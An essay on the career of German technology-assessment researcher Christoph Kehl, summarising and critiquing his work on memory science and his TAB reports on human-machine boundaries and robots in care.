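# Christoph Kehl: career and reports at the German Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment

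## From natural science and philosophy to the Bundestag's technology assessment office

Christoph Kehl is a researcher at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). TAB carries out technology assessment (TA) for the German federal parliament, examining the likely effects of technologies on society to inform public decisions about them. Kehl has written or co-written reports on the blurring of human-machine boundaries (2016, with Christopher Coenen), robots in care, autonomous weapon systems, digital farming, forests, building and recycling.

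Anyone who follows the German debate on AI and robotics is likely to run into these reports. According to TAB's *About us*, the Bundestag's specialist committees discuss the office's reports, the parliamentary groups debate them in plenary, and the public can read them free of charge. Members of rival parties therefore argue from the same text, so it helps to know who wrote it and under what rules.

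### Training and the work on memory

Kehl received a diploma in natural science from ETH Zurich in 1997 and an M.A. in philosophy from the Free University of Berlin in 2004, according to the notes on contributors in *Wie geht Kultur unter die Haut?* ("How does culture get under the skin?"; Niewöhner, Kehl and Beck 2008). At the time of the volume, he was working on a doctorate about how biomedicine constructs remembering and forgetting. His supervisors were Stefan Beck, professor of European ethnology at Berlin's Humboldt University, and Regine Kollek of the University of Hamburg. The Evangelisches Studienwerk Villigst, a Protestant scholarship foundation, funded the doctorate.

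The volume grew largely out of a workshop at the Humboldt University in December 2006, and its introduction, which Kehl wrote with Jörg Niewöhner and Beck, gives a fair idea of the group's aims. One of its examples is oxytocin, which a German newspaper had called the "cuddle hormone". Researchers in Zurich and Trier had first studied how support from other people and a nasal dose of oxytocin affected social stress. By 2005 the same line of work was appearing under titles such as "Oxytocin increases trust in humans". The experimenters had observed people playing games in which trusting cooperation benefited everyone. The three editors object that a behaviour with many biological and social causes had come to be treated as the effect of a single molecule.

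In his own chapter, "Die Verdrängung der Verdrängung" (roughly, "The repression of repression"), Kehl applies the same suspicion to memory. He compares Alzheimer's disease and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), two illnesses that diagnostic manuals define by disturbed remembering. He relies mainly on the philosopher Ian Hacking's concept of a "style of reasoning", a way of investigating that developed historically and determines which objects there are to study and which statements can be true or false. A sentence that counts as true in one style may be meaningless in another. The historian of science Arnold Davidson had argued that two such styles diverged in nineteenth-century medicine. In the anatomical style, an illness is a defect in an organ, while in the psychiatric style it is a disturbed function with no particular place in the body.

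According to Kehl, Alzheimer researchers look for a defect in the brain. In the 1980s molecular biologists worked out the structure of the protein deposits in patients' brains, and the field settled on the "amyloid cascade hypothesis", which holds that one of these proteins drives the loss of synapses and nerve cells. Researchers could then experiment on mice engineered to form the deposits. They had also come to treat memory as something to measure, an approach that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the late nineteenth century memorised nonsense syllables and counted how many he retained. Kehl sees a drawback in this way of studying the disease. In the mid-1990s the search for early signs produced a new diagnosis, "mild cognitive impairment", and estimates of its frequency among people over 65 ranged from 3 to 19 per cent, partly because researchers defined it differently.

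PTSD has a different history. The American Psychiatric Association added it to its diagnostic manual in 1980, under pressure from Vietnam veterans' associations. Its symptoms, such as nightmares, avoidance and constant agitation, also occur in depression and anxiety disorders, and only the memory of a traumatic event links them as a single illness. This view draws on Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet's idea that people can shut an unbearable experience out of consciousness and fall ill from it. Therapists who work in this tradition care most about what the patient cannot recall, which memory tests cannot detect.

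Kehl argues that the two illnesses have been converging. From the 1990s on, brain imaging and laboratory methods for studying fear led many biomedical researchers to regard PTSD as a brain disease, and they began to test drugs that might weaken traumatic memories. Concepts that could not be studied in a laboratory, especially repression, came to look like myths.

Kehl uses the "memory wars" of the 1980s and 1990s as his test case. In a growing number of abuse trials, the accusers relied on childhood memories that had surfaced only in therapy, sometimes under hypnosis. Experimental psychologists attacked the practice, and Kehl describes two studies by Richard McNally's group. In the first, the researchers showed words to three groups of women (abuse survivors with PTSD, survivors without it, and a control group) and told them to remember or forget each one. When the women later tried to recall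 all the words, those with PTSD had gaps for neutral and cheerful words but not for words like "incest", the reverse of what repression theory predicts. In the second study, people who firmly believed that aliens had abducted them listened to recordings of their own stories. Their measured stress reactions were stronger than those of traumatised Vietnam veterans confronted with their war experiences, which shows that a strong stress reaction does not prove that a memory is true.

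Kehl concedes that the therapists' methods made misreading and manipulation easy, but he doubts that laboratory research can settle what memory is. Researchers cannot ethically traumatise their subjects, and no mouse model reproduced the whole illness. Even ordinary memory tests can mislead, since an accountant with a badly damaged brain may still do well on a test with numbers. Kehl declines to take sides and calls both the Freudian and the biological categories social constructs of the nineteenth century. He ends by suggesting that scientific findings may not help people decide which of these categories to use in describing themselves as persons.

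That ending conflates two questions. Whether people tend to forget terrible events is an empirical question, and McNally's word test offers limited evidence on it. Whether a person is best described by buried suffering or by working cognition is a different kind of question, and Kehl has a point there. The chapter also deals almost entirely with concepts. Kehl sets funding and institutional alliances aside at the start, although he calls them relevant, so the reader does not learn how much the biological account owed its success to money rather than to its arguments.

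He returned to the subject in a book, *Zwischen Geist und Gehirn* ("Between mind and brain", 2014), whose subtitle refers to memory as an object of the life sciences. It is volume 18 in the series that the 2008 essays had opened. Judging by the chapter titles, the book gives much more room to what researchers do. Two chapters, on animal models and on the laboratory, take up some 80 of its 352 pages. Others deal with the measurement of the mind and the "materialisation of the soul". The longest, at 60 pages, is about representing and intervening in the age of postgenomics, the period after the sequencing of the human genome.

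According to the publisher's catalogue, the first edition appeared in 2014. The book is on the same subject as the doctorate, but the catalogue does not list it as the thesis. It is also unclear which university awarded the degree, since one supervisor taught in Berlin and the other worked in Hamburg.

Universität Hamburg's staff page *Dr. Christoph Kehl* lists him as a former member of the medicine group at BIOGUM, the university's research centre for biotechnology, society and the environment. The page gives a contact address for him at TAB, but no dates for his time at BIOGUM or his move. The earliest title on TAB's list of his publications is from January 2015, so he was writing for the office by then.

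### TAB and how it makes a report

The Bundestag took seventeen years to get its technology assessment office. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, proposed one in 1973. The US Congress had set up its own Office of Technology Assessment a year earlier, and many in Bonn saw it as a model. After two study commissions, the parties still could not agree on what form the office should take. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about fifteen people inside the Bundestag, while the Greens preferred a foundation. The governing CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP wanted to give the work to an institution outside parliament, and on 16 November 1989 they used their majority to adopt that plan, although the office now runs on consensus.

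The contract followed on 29 August 1990 and went to the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, which later became part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), for a three-year pilot phase. In March 1993 the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent. The same institute there, now called the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), has run TAB ever since. Its partners have changed over time and are currently the Institute for Futures Studies and Technology Assessment (IZT) and the innovation consultancy VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik. KIT has to compete for the contract, and in June 2023 the Bundestag's research committee, which is responsible for technology assessment, awarded it for another five years, to 31 August 2028. The head of ITAS, Armin Grunwald, has been responsible for the scientific quality of TAB's results since 2002.

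In the TAB chapter of its data handbook, the Bundestag (2025) gives three reasons for basing TAB outside parliament: closeness to existing expertise in Germany, administrative flexibility, and a smaller risk of political parties influencing the work. The third matters most for readers of the reports. TAB's staff take no instructions on their findings from KIT or the Bundestag.

A report starts with a proposal, which any committee or parliamentary group may put forward. TAB then writes a statement on whether research can answer the question, and with what aims and methods. The rapporteur group, with one member of parliament from each parliamentary group, discusses the topic's scientific, political and social importance with TAB and selects proposals by consensus. The research committee then makes the formal decision and agrees a budget and timetable with the head of TAB.

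A project team then studies the subject, talks to experts and identifies where scientists or interest groups disagree. TAB proposes that the committee commission expert opinions on the central questions from outside specialists or institutes. Much of the team's work is evaluating and combining these opinions, so a TAB report usually draws on several commissioned studies as well as the team's own research. The team may also hold workshops in the Bundestag on interim results, and it often involves companies, public authorities, civil society groups or ordinary citizens in the project.

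The rapporteur group reviews the final report, comments on it and recommends to the research committee whether to accept it. Once accepted, the report normally appears as a Bundestag printed paper, in the same numbered series as bills and motions. For many reports, TAB also publishes a TAB-Fokus, a four-page summary for a wider readership. Other committees then take up the reports that concern them. Between 2017 and March 2022, by the Bundestag's count, the research committee took the lead on five TAB reports and other committees on eight, including three each for the health and environment committees.

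Kai Gehring, then chairman of the research committee, told TATuP, a German journal for technology assessment, that all parliamentary groups commission and adopt the reports by consensus so that debate can proceed "on a common factual basis". This is the client's view of its own arrangement, so it deserves a little caution. Because the groups choose topics by consensus, a single group can keep a question off the programme. A group that votes to accept a report agrees that the work is sound enough to publish, but not necessarily with every option in it.

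Kehl's own views are easier to find in the essays and interviews published under his name than in his TAB reports. In the 2008 chapter he writes in the first person, refers to "my central thesis", says what he finds more interesting than the quarrel itself, and ends with a view of his own that a critic can hold him to. A TAB report must disclose and justify its assumptions and value judgements, and it sets out options for members of parliament who want quite different things. If it lists a ban, a funding programme and a wait-and-see approach, that doesn't mean Kehl favours any of them. Readers also can't easily tell which part of a jointly written report is his, or where an outside expert's opinion ends and the office's judgement begins.

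Authors still shape the reports. Within the office's conventions, they decide how to frame a question, which disagreements deserve a chapter and how much weight to give a weak study.

### An early study: what does nature cost?

Kehl's first titles on TAB's lists are about the value of nature. In January 2015 he published a TAB-Fokus, "Valorization of Biodiversity", as sole author. That year he also published a book with Arnold Sauter, *Was kostet die Natur?* ("What does nature cost?"), through the Berlin publisher edition sigma. Until 2019 TAB regularly placed selected reports with commercial publishers to reach readers who would not order a parliamentary paper.

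The book's subtitle refers to both the value of biodiversity and its *Inwertsetzung*, roughly "valorization", which means bringing something into economic life as a thing of value. A study can estimate what a wetland is worth to the downstream towns it protects from floods, but valorization begins only when somebody acts on that estimate, for instance by paying the landowner to leave the wetland alone. A parliament has to keep the measurement of value separate from valorization, which is a policy choice with winners and losers.

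The topic has more in common with Kehl's decade with memory research than it first appears to. In both cases, a method of measurement is meant to make something unwieldy manageable, and one has to ask what it leaves out. Ebbinghaus's syllables made memory countable by leaving out the biography of the person remembering. A price makes a species or a landscape comparable with a road or a harvest, but whatever people value in it that no price can express can easily be lost. As a philosopher with a science diploma, Kehl was well placed to handle this sort of problem. It is unclear how far he saw the connection himself, and under TAB's rules parliament chose the topic.

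Sauter was an experienced partner, named on TAB reports from 1995 onwards. His TAB books cover genetic testing, biobanks, food, gene doping and, with Katrin Gerlinger, performance-enhancing drugs. In 2008, the year of Kehl's memory chapter, Sauter and three colleagues published a TAB book on neuroscience and its challenge to society, *Einsichten und Eingriffe in das Gehirn* ("Insights into and interventions in the brain"). Two of those colleagues, Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Revermann, later wrote with Kehl as well, on autonomous weapons and on forests. Kehl thus joined an office where some colleagues already knew his old field and staff were used to moving between subjects.

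## The 2016 report on humans and machines, with Christopher Coenen

Kehl returned to the subject of the brain with a TAB project that ran from 2014 to 2016. The Bundestag's Committee on the Digital Agenda had proposed the topic, and the research committee commissioned the study. Parliament wanted to know whether the growing closeness of people and machines already called for political action or regulation. The study appeared in July 2016 as TAB report 167, *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung* (Kehl and Coenen 2016). It describes how engineers are giving machines abilities that only humans used to have, while doctors are connecting devices to human nervous systems. Kehl and Coenen call the whole process "Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung", roughly the blurring of human-machine boundaries.

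Christopher Coenen is a political scientist who has worked at ITAS since 2003 and heads a research group there. He has advised parliaments on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires. The chapter on visions of the future often cites his earlier work, but the introduction does not specify which author wrote each chapter.

Much of the report's material came from four short expert opinions from 2014. Ulrich Hofmann in Freiburg wrote about interfaces between electronics and the nervous system. Sven Behnke, for a Fraunhofer institute in Sankt Augustin, and Stefan Schaal, based in Santa Monica, each covered robotics, machine learning and AI. Bruno Gransche and Philine Warnke, from another Fraunhofer institute in Karlsruhe, examined the visions attached to both fields. The technical chapters follow these opinions closely, often for pages at a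 time, so much of the report's "state of the art" is the view of three specialists two years before publication, with some later news added.

TAB also chose the theme for its 25th anniversary, which it celebrated on 2 December 2015 in the foyer of the Bundestag's Paul-Löbe-Haus, according to TAB's *Human-machine interaction*.

### Visions from 1929 and 1965

The report has almost thirty pages on cyborgs and superintelligence before any account of the technology. Kehl and Coenen begin there because, they argue, visions of the future already affect the present by helping to justify public funding programmes and influencing what engineers build.

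Most of these visions are transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human condition, such as ageing and suffering. In a 1929 essay, the physicist John D. Bernal imagined surgeons joining nerves to machines until only the brain was left, alive in a cylinder and equipped with artificial senses and limbs. The brains would link up electrically, replace dying members while keeping their memories, and set off into space. The rest of humanity would stay behind in a rural idyll, secretly controlled from above, that Bernal called a human zoo.

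The "intelligence explosion" is a more recent idea. In 1965 the mathematician Irving J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could build an even more intelligent one, which could do the same, and so on. Such a machine might be the last invention people ever had to make, provided they could keep it under control.

Kehl and Coenen find little in the debate of the 2010s that goes beyond Bernal and Good. The computer industry's role was new. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were paying for research on these questions, and Musk and Thiel also joined the public debate. In spring 2014 Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's greatest mistake. Other well-known people followed with warnings, several of them advisers to the same few institutes. Kehl and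 Coenen think that people who warn of a conscious superintelligence also advertise it, since they draw attention to a technology that does not exist.

This explains well how a small circle came to set the newspapers' agenda, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the circle's claims. Good's argument depends on whether machines can design better machines, and its age has no bearing on that. Kehl and Coenen partly allow for this, writing that the influence of a few people is no reason either to ignore the debate or to assume the matter is urgent. They add that until scientific breakthroughs justify these visions, discussing them is more like a thought experiment.

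The chapter's survey ends with the December 2015 announcement that Musk and others would fund OpenAI, a research organisation that would make its results public. The authors report a suspicion that Musk, despite his warnings, simply wanted to compete with Google. OpenAI has since become one of the world's leading AI companies.

### Neurotechnology: Helmut Dubiel's switch

Nerve cells communicate by electrical signals, so devices can connect with them. Recording devices pick up the signals and turn them into commands for a computer or an artificial arm. Stimulating devices send current into the nerves or the brain. Both kinds can be worn on the skin or implanted.

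An electrode on the scalp requires no surgery, but it picks up the combined activity of some 70 million cells, and the skull and skin distort the signal. An electrode on the surface of the brain picks up the activity of about one million cells. Only tiny electrodes inside the brain tissue can record individual cells.

Scalp recordings had already helped severely paralysed people to write. In one common system, letters appear at random on a screen, and the brain produces a recognisable wave about 300 milliseconds after the user notices the right one. Kehl and Coenen give a typical writing speed of one or two characters a minute and a record of about ten. They remark that for a healthy user, such a system would be at best as useful as a mouse button that sticks.

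Implanted electrodes did better. Two American groups had used them to let paralysed patients control robotic arms, in some cases more than five years after the operation. But such electrodes usually stop working within weeks because the body encloses them in scar tissue.

For people who had lost an arm, surgeons could also redirect the remaining arm nerves into the chest muscle, which amplifies their signals enough to control a prosthesis. TAB-Brief's *Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzungen* (2015), which presented interim findings, predicted that this method would become the standard for arm amputations within ten years. The final report, a year later, predicted that this would happen within two decades for full amputations.

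Stimulating devices were much further along. More than 300,000 people worldwide had a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve to replace lost hearing. About 125,000 had received electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and several other disorders.

One of them was the sociologist Helmut Dubiel, who described the experience in a 2006 book. The stimulator badly impaired his speech. A year after the operation, a neurologist suggested switching it off as an experiment, and his voice and ability to think returned within a second. But with the device off, he had tremor and depression. When he switched it on again, the depression lifted at once, and friends he telephoned thought he had fallen in love. He was fascinated by how easy this was, but also found its banality somehow humiliating.

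Kehl and Coenen also consider whether such devices could improve healthy people. Their test case is Enno Park, the founder of a German cyborg association, who has a cochlear implant. At a loud concert he can filter out the noise and sometimes hears better than people with normal hearing, but in many other situations he hears less well than most people. In principle, the implant could be reprogrammed to pick up ultrasound, but Kehl and Coenen see no use for this that would justify operating on a healthy person. Devices worn on the skin require no operation but offer healthy users almost no benefit. The forecast on enhancement is based largely on this dilemma, which better electronics alone will not resolve.

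Even for patients, a working device did not guarantee lasting help. The Freehand system, which the US regulator had approved, let people with paralysed arms and legs grip objects. It was unprofitable, and its maker stopped selling it in about 1998. Long-term support for the remaining users is hardly possible, and in most cases surgeons eventually remove the electrodes.

The most advanced implants recorded and stimulated at once. US regulators had recently approved one for epilepsy that sends current only when it detects signs of a seizure. In a clinical study, it halved the number of seizures. Still, experts expected such systems to need at least another 10 to 20 years of development before they could be in broad clinical use.

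### AI and robotics: champions at Go, falling robots

Kehl and Coenen distinguish "strong" AI, a machine with general human intelligence and consciousness, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems. They write that researchers had largely lost interest in strong AI but were getting impressive results with weak AI. Their best example was AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, which had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go a few months earlier, in March 2016. It had learned first from expert games and then from thousands of games against itself. The win surprised even specialists, because humans had seemed likely to stay ahead at Go for much longer.

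Kehl and Coenen doubted that the success of learning programs would carry over to machines that have to act in the physical world. Those programs did well where experts had prepared the data and chosen the settings. A robot has to produce much of its own data by trying things out, and a bad attempt can damage the robot or whatever is near it. It is also hard to define a robot's goal mathematically, for example when the task is to stir soup with a spoon.

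A humanoid robot's body is also hard to control, because it often has more than 50 dimensions of movement. To make a robot fetch a cup, programmers had to break the job into steps, such as finding the cupboard, opening the door and grasping the cup, and then program or train each one. A small change in the surroundings could still make the whole task fail.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency held from 2012 to 2015, showed how limited robots still were. They had to cross rubble, climb a ladder and open doors on a disaster course, with help from human operators. After years of development, many could not even walk on level ground without falling over. TAB-Brief had already cited the Fukushima reactor disaster, when no robot capable of giving useful help was available, although Japan was probably the leading country in robotics.

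### What the report expected

Kehl and Coenen concluded that the popular visions went far beyond what the technology could do. They expected neither technical improvement of human beings on a socially relevant scale nor an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future. Established implants only partly made up for severe losses and carried risks. AI's successes were confined to learning software, which in their view showed no intelligent or autonomous behaviour in the human sense. A takeover by machines therefore seemed a negligible prospect for the time being.

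The second half of this argument depends on an unsupported assumption that a powerful AI needs a body. Kehl and Coenen judge the danger from AI mainly by the difficulties of building service robots, which have to combine perception, planning and manipulation, but Good's self-improving machine did not need a body. Some researchers did hold a similar assumption, the "embodiment hypothesis", which says that intelligence develops only in a body that interacts with a rich environment. The report describes this view as a turning point in AI research but does not defend it as a limit on what software could do.

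Kehl and Coenen also thought that talk of cyborgs and superintelligence distracted people from changes that were already happening. Those changes concern the concept of action. In law and everyday morality, only persons act. They set their own goals and choose the means, including machines, so others can hold them responsible. A robot that plans its own movements fits badly into this scheme because it acts in a functional sense without being a person. If it injures someone, it may be hard to say who is responsible.

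Brain stimulators also disturb the scheme, because a person can be both in control and under control. Dubiel, for example, operated a device that altered his own mood and thinking. Some patients become manic under stimulation, see nothing wrong with their condition and refuse to have the settings changed, while the people around them take a very different view. This makes informed consent difficult, since the operation can change the personality of the patient who has to judge it. Kehl and Coenen leave open whether doctors should go by what the patient thinks before the operation or afterwards. TAB names accountability, self-determination and identity as the basic concepts that may be weakened in this way.

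This is the most original part of the study, and it is clearly linked to Kehl's work on memory, where he also asked how people's idea of themselves changes when biomedicine redescribes the mind. It is less satisfying as an answer to parliament, because it gives little guidance on what to regulate. Kehl and Coenen call for an early debate among scientists, politicians, companies and likely users. They want each field of application discussed separately, because the moral problems depend on the setting, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to organise such a debate. They name care as the obvious field to examine next, and a follow-up study did so.

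Kehl pursued the theme in two later texts under his own name. One is a 2018 essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a political journal for general readers. The other is a chapter, published by De Gruyter, on the possibilities and limits of ethical technology design, which tries to build moral values into a device during its development. The chapter discusses "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to make a company or project look responsible without changing much. The 2016 proposal carries the same risk, because a debate that includes the manufacturers but binds nobody to its results can easily turn into advertising.

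### The forecast in late 2026

The report's judgement on AI no longer holds. AI's successes now extend beyond narrow learning programs. General-purpose models carry out long tasks on their own, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. Kehl and Coenen saw no need to take the visions seriously without certain breakthroughs, which have now happened, at least in intellectual ability. Their definition of strong AI also included consciousness. Whether machines can be conscious remains unsettled, but they can already do a great deal of intellectual work.

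The forecast about an intelligence explosion still holds if taken literally, since people still direct the research and no machine has set off Good's runaway chain of successors, but the reasons behind it no longer hold. AI systems now help to build the next AI systems, which is where Good's argument begins. They gained this ability as software, largely by learning from text, while robots still had trouble with stairs and cupboards. The report's main mistake was using robotics to measure the progress of AI.

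Kehl and Coenen were more accurate about robots themselves. They expected complex humanoid machines to remain difficult to develop for a long time and to enter everyday life gradually. Humanoids have improved a good deal and can do some factory work in trials, but few people have one that does their housework.

The forecast on human enhancement still holds. Healthy people are not having brain surgery in significant numbers to sharpen their senses or thinking, and the old objection that the operation is risky and the benefit doubtful still applies. It is too early to judge the timetable for implants that both record and stimulate, because the estimate of at least 10 to 20 years comes from Hofmann's 2014 opinion and the longer period ends in 2034.

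The argument about action and responsibility has become more pressing. An AI agent that sends messages or buys things for its user acts in exactly the functional sense that the report describes, and when it does harm, somebody has to answer for it. In 2016 Kehl and Coenen had robots in mind and expected them to spread slowly enough to leave time for political decisions, but parliaments have had much less time with software agents.

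## The 2018 report on robots in care

Care was a natural topic for a follow-up to the 2016 study because it raises questions about responsibility and self-determination every day. For example, a robot may lift or wash a frail person who is unable to object. The research committee had also proposed robots in care as a separate topic, so TAB dealt with both requests in one project.

Kehl led the project and is the sole author of the resulting TAB report 177. According to TAB's *Can robots contribute to good care?* (2018), he prepared it from 2016 to 2017. The Bundestag printed it in June 2018 as paper 19/2790, *Robotik und assistive Neurotechnologien in der Pflege* ("Robotics and assistive neurotechnologies in care"). TAB's *Robotics and assistive neurotechnologies in the care sector* lists the project's questions: how robots can contribute to good care, whether the rules on safety, liability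 and data protection are adequate, and how to steer development towards machines that people need and accept.

Kehl again relied on outside experts. Birgit Graf and Karin Röhricht, engineers at the Fraunhofer institute for automation in Stuttgart, wrote about how such robots are developed. Manfred Hülsken-Giesler and Hartmut Remmers covered nursing science and ethics, and Philipp Richter covered the law. Graf also read the draft. Her institute was developing several of the robots in the report, including the two in Kehl's detailed case studies. She knew better than most why robots get stuck at the prototype stage, but much of what members of parliament read about her institute's robots came from the people building them.

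### An ageing country

The number of people in Germany who needed care rose from about 2 million in 1997 to 2.9 million in 2015. Kehl cites a forecast of 3.45 million for 2030 and 4.57 million for 2050. The group that pays for and provides care is shrinking. The Federal Statistical Office expected the share of the population aged 20 to 64 to fall from 61 per cent in 2013 to 51 per cent in 2060, and the share aged 80 or over to rise from 5 to 13 per cent.

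Geriatric nurses were already scarce at the end of 2016, with 36 unemployed for every 100 vacancies. Estimates of the future shortage ranged from 193,000 nurses in 2025 to 352,000 full-time posts in 2030. Kehl treats these figures with caution, since they generally assume that politicians do nothing about the problem. The forecast of care needs dates from 2015, before a 2017 reform widened the definition of who needs care. The official assessors expected the reform to add 200,000 people in the first year alone, so the forecast was probably too low by the time parliament printed it.

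Kehl accepts that the shortage is serious, but not that it makes robots unavoidable. He writes that people who argue this way turn a question about migration, the labour market and social policy into a technical one, and imagine robots far more capable than any that exist. He has a point, because low pay and poor working conditions were among the main reasons the job attracted too few people, and robots alone change neither.

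### The robots and the evidence for them

Engineers have been building robots for care since the late 1980s, with little commercial success. In a 2015 survey that Kehl cites, Bedaf and colleagues counted 107 robots meant to support older people at home, of which only six were on sale.

In the Deutscher Bundestag paper, Kehl sorts care robots by purpose. Some give physical help, some provide company or contact with others, and some help people move.

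The most successful physical helpers were also the simplest. A feeding aid such as Bestic only pushes food onto a spoon and brings it close to the user's mouth, but this lets a person who cannot use her arms eat without another person's help. Care-O-bot, a household assistant that Graf's institute had been developing since the late 1990s, was much more complex. The fourth version, from 2015, has two arms and a touchscreen in its head. Its predecessor had drawn water from a dispenser and offered it to care home residents in a trial. By 2018 a simplified version was guiding customers around shops, but the complete robot was still a research platform. It was expensive and prone to errors, and it was hard to guarantee a frail person's safety in an ordinary, cluttered home.

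Developers therefore turned to care homes, where a robot can work for more of the day and recover its cost sooner. Carers spend up to a fifth of their time on tasks such as fetching linen and meals. The "intelligent care trolley", one of Kehl's two case studies, was meant to drive itself to the ward, record what the staff took from it and refill itself at an automated store. A prototype existed, and the manufacturer planned a version close to production for 2018. The other case study, a lifting device that would drive to the bed and adjust itself to the patient's position, was much further from use. Its developers had only a mechanical prototype, which they could not yet try with patients.

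Paro, the best known of the social robots, looks like a baby seal, moves its head and flippers, makes seal noises and responds to touch. It costs about 6,000 euros. Care homes use it mostly in group therapy for people with dementia, as a hygienic substitute for a live animal. Early studies were promising, but long-term effects were unknown, and the first large randomised trial, in Australia, had only recently begun. A Swedish team built a cheaper robot cat, JustoCat, partly because Paro's movements and cries frightened some people with advanced dementia. JustoCat breathes, miaows and purrs. Kehl considers its first positive results too weak to rely on.

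Other social robots connect people with each other. Giraff is a video screen on wheels that a relative can steer remotely through an older person's home. About 150 were in use worldwide. Kehl expected this type to sell well because it is simple and has uses far beyond care, but he cites no study of whether it reduces loneliness.

Mobility aids include walking frames that detect obstacles and brake, and exoskeletons, which are motorised supports worn on the body. One version of the Japanese exoskeleton HAL protects carers' lower backs when they lift patients. It reads electrical signals from the muscles to detect the movement the wearer intends. HAL received approval for European hospitals in 2013, but exoskeletons in general cost between 20,000 and 100,000 euros, weighed up to 40 kilograms and often ran for only a few hours.

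HAL was also probably the only product on the market that combined robotics with neurotechnology. Neurotechnology otherwise plays a small part in the study, despite the study's title. Kehl thought the dilemma from the 2016 report applied here too, because implants were too risky for everyday assistance and scalp electrodes helped only the few people who cannot use their muscles.

Kehl expected simple machines with little autonomy to dominate for many years. Technical difficulties explain much of this, but TAB also reports that various experts thought developers had paid too little attention to what people in care need. The robotic walking frames support that view, because they were comparatively easy to build and had a large potential market, yet none of the prototypes had become a commercial success.

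### What good care is

Kehl begins his ethical analysis with the question of what good care is, rather than with arguments for and against robots. Without an answer, nobody can say whether a machine contributes to good care.

Since the 1980s the nursing profession has organised its work as a "care process". A nurse assesses what a person needs, plans measures, carries them out, evaluates the result and then repeats the cycle. This makes care easier to document, compare and hand over to computers. Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers regard this process as only half of the job. A nurse also has to understand how each person experiences their illness and what they want, because a general rule that is well supported by research may still be wrong for that person. This understanding takes experience, empathy and physical closeness.

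Kehl rejects the idea that robots should do the mechanical tasks while people look after feelings, because the same task often involves both. Feeding someone with severe dementia gets food into her, but it is also one of the times in the day when another person sits with her. If a home treats meals as a mechanical problem, that contact can easily disappear.

Kehl proposed a different test, taken from the nursing scientists. A robot is justified if it gives carers useful information or frees time for personal care. Its use is questionable if it reduces opportunities for contact, pushes the emotional side of care into the background or replaces carers altogether. This test is better but much less convenient, because the answer depends on the home as well as the machine, so manufacturers cannot certify in advance that a robot is good for care. For example, a self-driving trolley passes if nurses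 spend the time it saves with residents, but not if the manager uses the saving to cut a post. Kehl thought such cuts quite possible, since care homes were short of money and robots were expensive.

### More independence, or less

Robots can make people more independent. Someone with a feeding aid doesn't have to wait for help at every meal, and sensors that detect a fall may let an anxious person stay in her own flat. But those sensors work by recording how she lives. A satellite tracker lets someone with dementia go out alone, but it also lets others control where she goes.

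Asking for consent, the usual answer, works for people who understand what they are agreeing to. But many people with advanced dementia cannot give informed consent, and Kehl finds no convincing solution for them.

Physical help raises the same conflict. Kehl leaves open whether a robot may lift a fallen person to her feet against her will for her own good, but says that no machine may treat people as objects to be managed, for instance by washing them or taking them to the toilet just because the timetable requires it. A robot that touches people must therefore notice a refusal and stop. In 2018 this ruled out most unsupervised contact, because robots could not interpret people's behaviour well enough. Kehl adds that nobody has a general right to care without any robots. Parliament could require providers to offer such care, but would have to weigh this against their freedom to run their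 businesses.

Social law also poses a less obvious threat to people's interests. Until 2017 the care insurance measured need mainly by the minutes of help a person required. Since the reform it has measured how independent she is, and she counts as independent if she can do something without another person, even with an aid. A robot that helps her eat could therefore lower her official level of need, and with it her claim to human help. This was still hypothetical, since the insurers' lists of approved aids consisted mostly of conventional equipment. It is nevertheless one of the study's most useful points for members of parliament, because it concerns a law they had just passed and could amend.

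### Safety, liability and data protection

Most care robots have no medical purpose, so they fall under ordinary product safety law. Their manufacturers check that they meet European rules, whereas an independent body checks higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. An international standard from 2014, ISO 13482, covers the hazards of personal assistance robots, but it is not binding in itself. Care homes must maintain their equipment, but in 2018 they did not have to have robots inspected regularly, as cars are. Kehl considers this a possible gap, especially for robots that learn, because their behaviour can change after the sale.

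A resident injured by a robot could claim damages from the home only if she proved that the home was at fault, for example because it had neglected maintenance. She could also claim from the manufacturer without proving fault, but she would have to show that a defect in the robot caused her injury. Kehl calls these hurdles almost insurmountable for a frail person dealing with a complicated machine. If the robot had learned the harmful behaviour in use, it might be impossible to establish who was responsible.

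Kehl proposes strict liability for the operator, as with cars, possibly combined with compulsory insurance. The home would then pay even if it had done nothing wrong. This would help victims considerably, but it would also raise costs for homes that could already hardly afford the robots, and Kehl does not work out who should bear those costs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018, a month before parliament printed the report. It allows the use of personal data with consent or on another legal basis. Because consent is doubtful for many people in care, Kehl recommends relying on other legal grounds, but he finds the regulation too vague to determine what a robot may record in someone's bedroom. He is more hopeful about two of its provisions. Operators must assess the risks of high-risk technologies, which would usually include care robots, before using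 them, and manufacturers can voluntarily have their products certified.

### What parliament could do

Kehl saw no urgent need for regulation because nobody could tell whether robots would ever become common in care. But he wanted parliament to settle the open questions before that happened, perhaps in a federal law on assistance robots.

He gives more space to how such machines are developed. He says developers should first study what residents and staff need, examine the ethical effects while the design can still change, and then test the robot under realistic conditions. This takes years, and manufacturers were wary of a fragmented market with little money, so most projects depended on public funding in their early stages. Kehl found that Germany had no overall strategy for service robots, unlike Japan, South Korea and the United States.

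He also recommends "lighthouses", care providers that would try out simple versions of promising robots early. They could show whether a machine works and pays for itself, and give the public something concrete to discuss. The idea is sensible because evidence was scarce, but a home that gets money and attention for pioneering a robot has reasons to find it useful, so someone else should evaluate the results.

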